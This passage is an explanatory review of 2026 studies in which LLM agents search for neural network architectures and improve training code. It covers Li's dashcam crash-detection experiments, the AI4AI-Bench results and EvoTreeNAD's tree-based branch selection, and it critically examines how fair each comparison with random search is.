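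The search could use only the alternatives the model had provided. For the physics task Darcy Flow, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 all started from a Fourier Neural Operator, a type of network known for such problems. Conventional search improved only Opus's version, because only Opus had written a substantially different option for the central layers. GPT-5.4 also built usable search spaces, but Haiku and the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes failed to.

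### More than 10,000 experiments on crash videos

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, gives agents more credit. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days searching for a network that recognizes collisions in dashcam videos. They completed 10,469 experiments on up to 16 GPUs, using about 3,200 GPU-hours. Each experiment combined one of six pretrained image or video networks, one of five ways to process the sequence of frames, and various training settings. After 50 experiments, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.965 for random search.

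The comparison favors the agents, because they had completed more than 7,000 experiments before the 50 counted as their first. Li counts only the 3,003 experiments that followed the last of several bug fixes. Random search started from scratch and tested only 172 configurations in all.

Li argues that the agents really searched for architectures, because the choice of backbone and sequence method explained 94% of the variation in results. With equal numbers of experiments for each combination, the share was 50%. Most of the explained variation came from the choice of V-JEPA 2, a video network that people had designed and trained. During the first ten days, the agents tried only networks made for still images. Fifty random draws from the final list of six backbones would include V-JEPA 2 more than 99.9% of the time, and the best results of random search all used it too.

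The agents also failed to notice serious bugs in the program that ran their experiments. In about 8,975 experiments, it silently ran something other than what they had specified, for instance by ignoring their choice of loss function. The agents kept drawing conclusions from these results until people found the bugs. As people fixed them, the best score on the paper's main measure rose in steps from 0.848 to 0.925. The comparison with random search must use a different measure, because its scores are higher than 0.925.

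### Newer models and the training algorithm

Newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 on a related problem, improving the training algorithms of ten research projects. An agent had four hours on one GPU to change a project's code. The changed code then ran for up to 12 hours, and a hidden test measured the resulting model. Chi and colleagues scaled the results so that the project's original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.

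The agents averaged 0.166, and the best system, which used Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent made the project worse. These averages understate the agents' performance, because a perfect score can require a perplexity of 1, which no model can reach on real text. There is also no comparison with a human researcher given the same four hours.

Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted only settings, training time or model size, and their average score was 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through its objective, learning rule or data, and averaged 0.226. When Chi and colleagues raised the agents' reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest, the share of these deeper changes grew from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Deeper changes went with better results, but the models that made them may also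 have been better at everything else. At least part of the agents' tendency to make small adjustments therefore came from how much they reasoned, and it can change with the next model.

### One agent in sequence or many at once

None of these experiments compares one agent working alone with many agents working in parallel on the same computing budget. Liu and colleagues' teams all had 16 agents, and Ferreira and colleagues' methods all ran one trial at a time. Liu and colleagues describe two other systems from 2026 that divide the work differently. In AIRA-Compose, agents search independently and pool their designs, while SwarmResearch selects which branch of a search to extend next.

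A related question is whether a language model should build on earlier designs at all. Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTreeNAD*, compared asking the model for many architectures directly with a method that adds one design at a time to a family tree. Asking directly is the nearest equivalent of random search in an open space of code, where programs drawn at random can't be expected to work, and all of the resulting architectures could train at the same time. The tree method starts with an empty tree and no seed architecture. At each step it selects a branch, shows the model the designs and scores along it, and adds the model's next variation.

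The difficulty lies in choosing the branch. Suppose three families each contain four designs, with these scores:

| Family | Scores | Best | Average | Average of the top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.8 |

Choosing by best score selects family A, whose one high score may have been luck. Choosing by average score selects B, which has no failures but no very good designs. EvoTreeNAD averages only a top share of the scores and therefore selects C, which produces good designs most often. The program starts from the root again at every step, so it can return to an old branch when a newer one scores poorly. Yu and colleagues proved that choosing by best score amounts to a greedy search, which makes several variations, keeps the best and never returns to the others.

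In the controlled study on CIFAR-10, the family tree did better than the greedy search, the full average, or asking the language model for architectures directly. Learning from earlier results therefore helped, as it had in the AutoML-Zero space but not in the DARTS space. The best networks reached an error of 2.05% on CIFAR-10, averaged over several training runs. AmoebaNet-B had reached 2.13% in 2018, which is eight more misclassified images out of the 10,000 in the test set.
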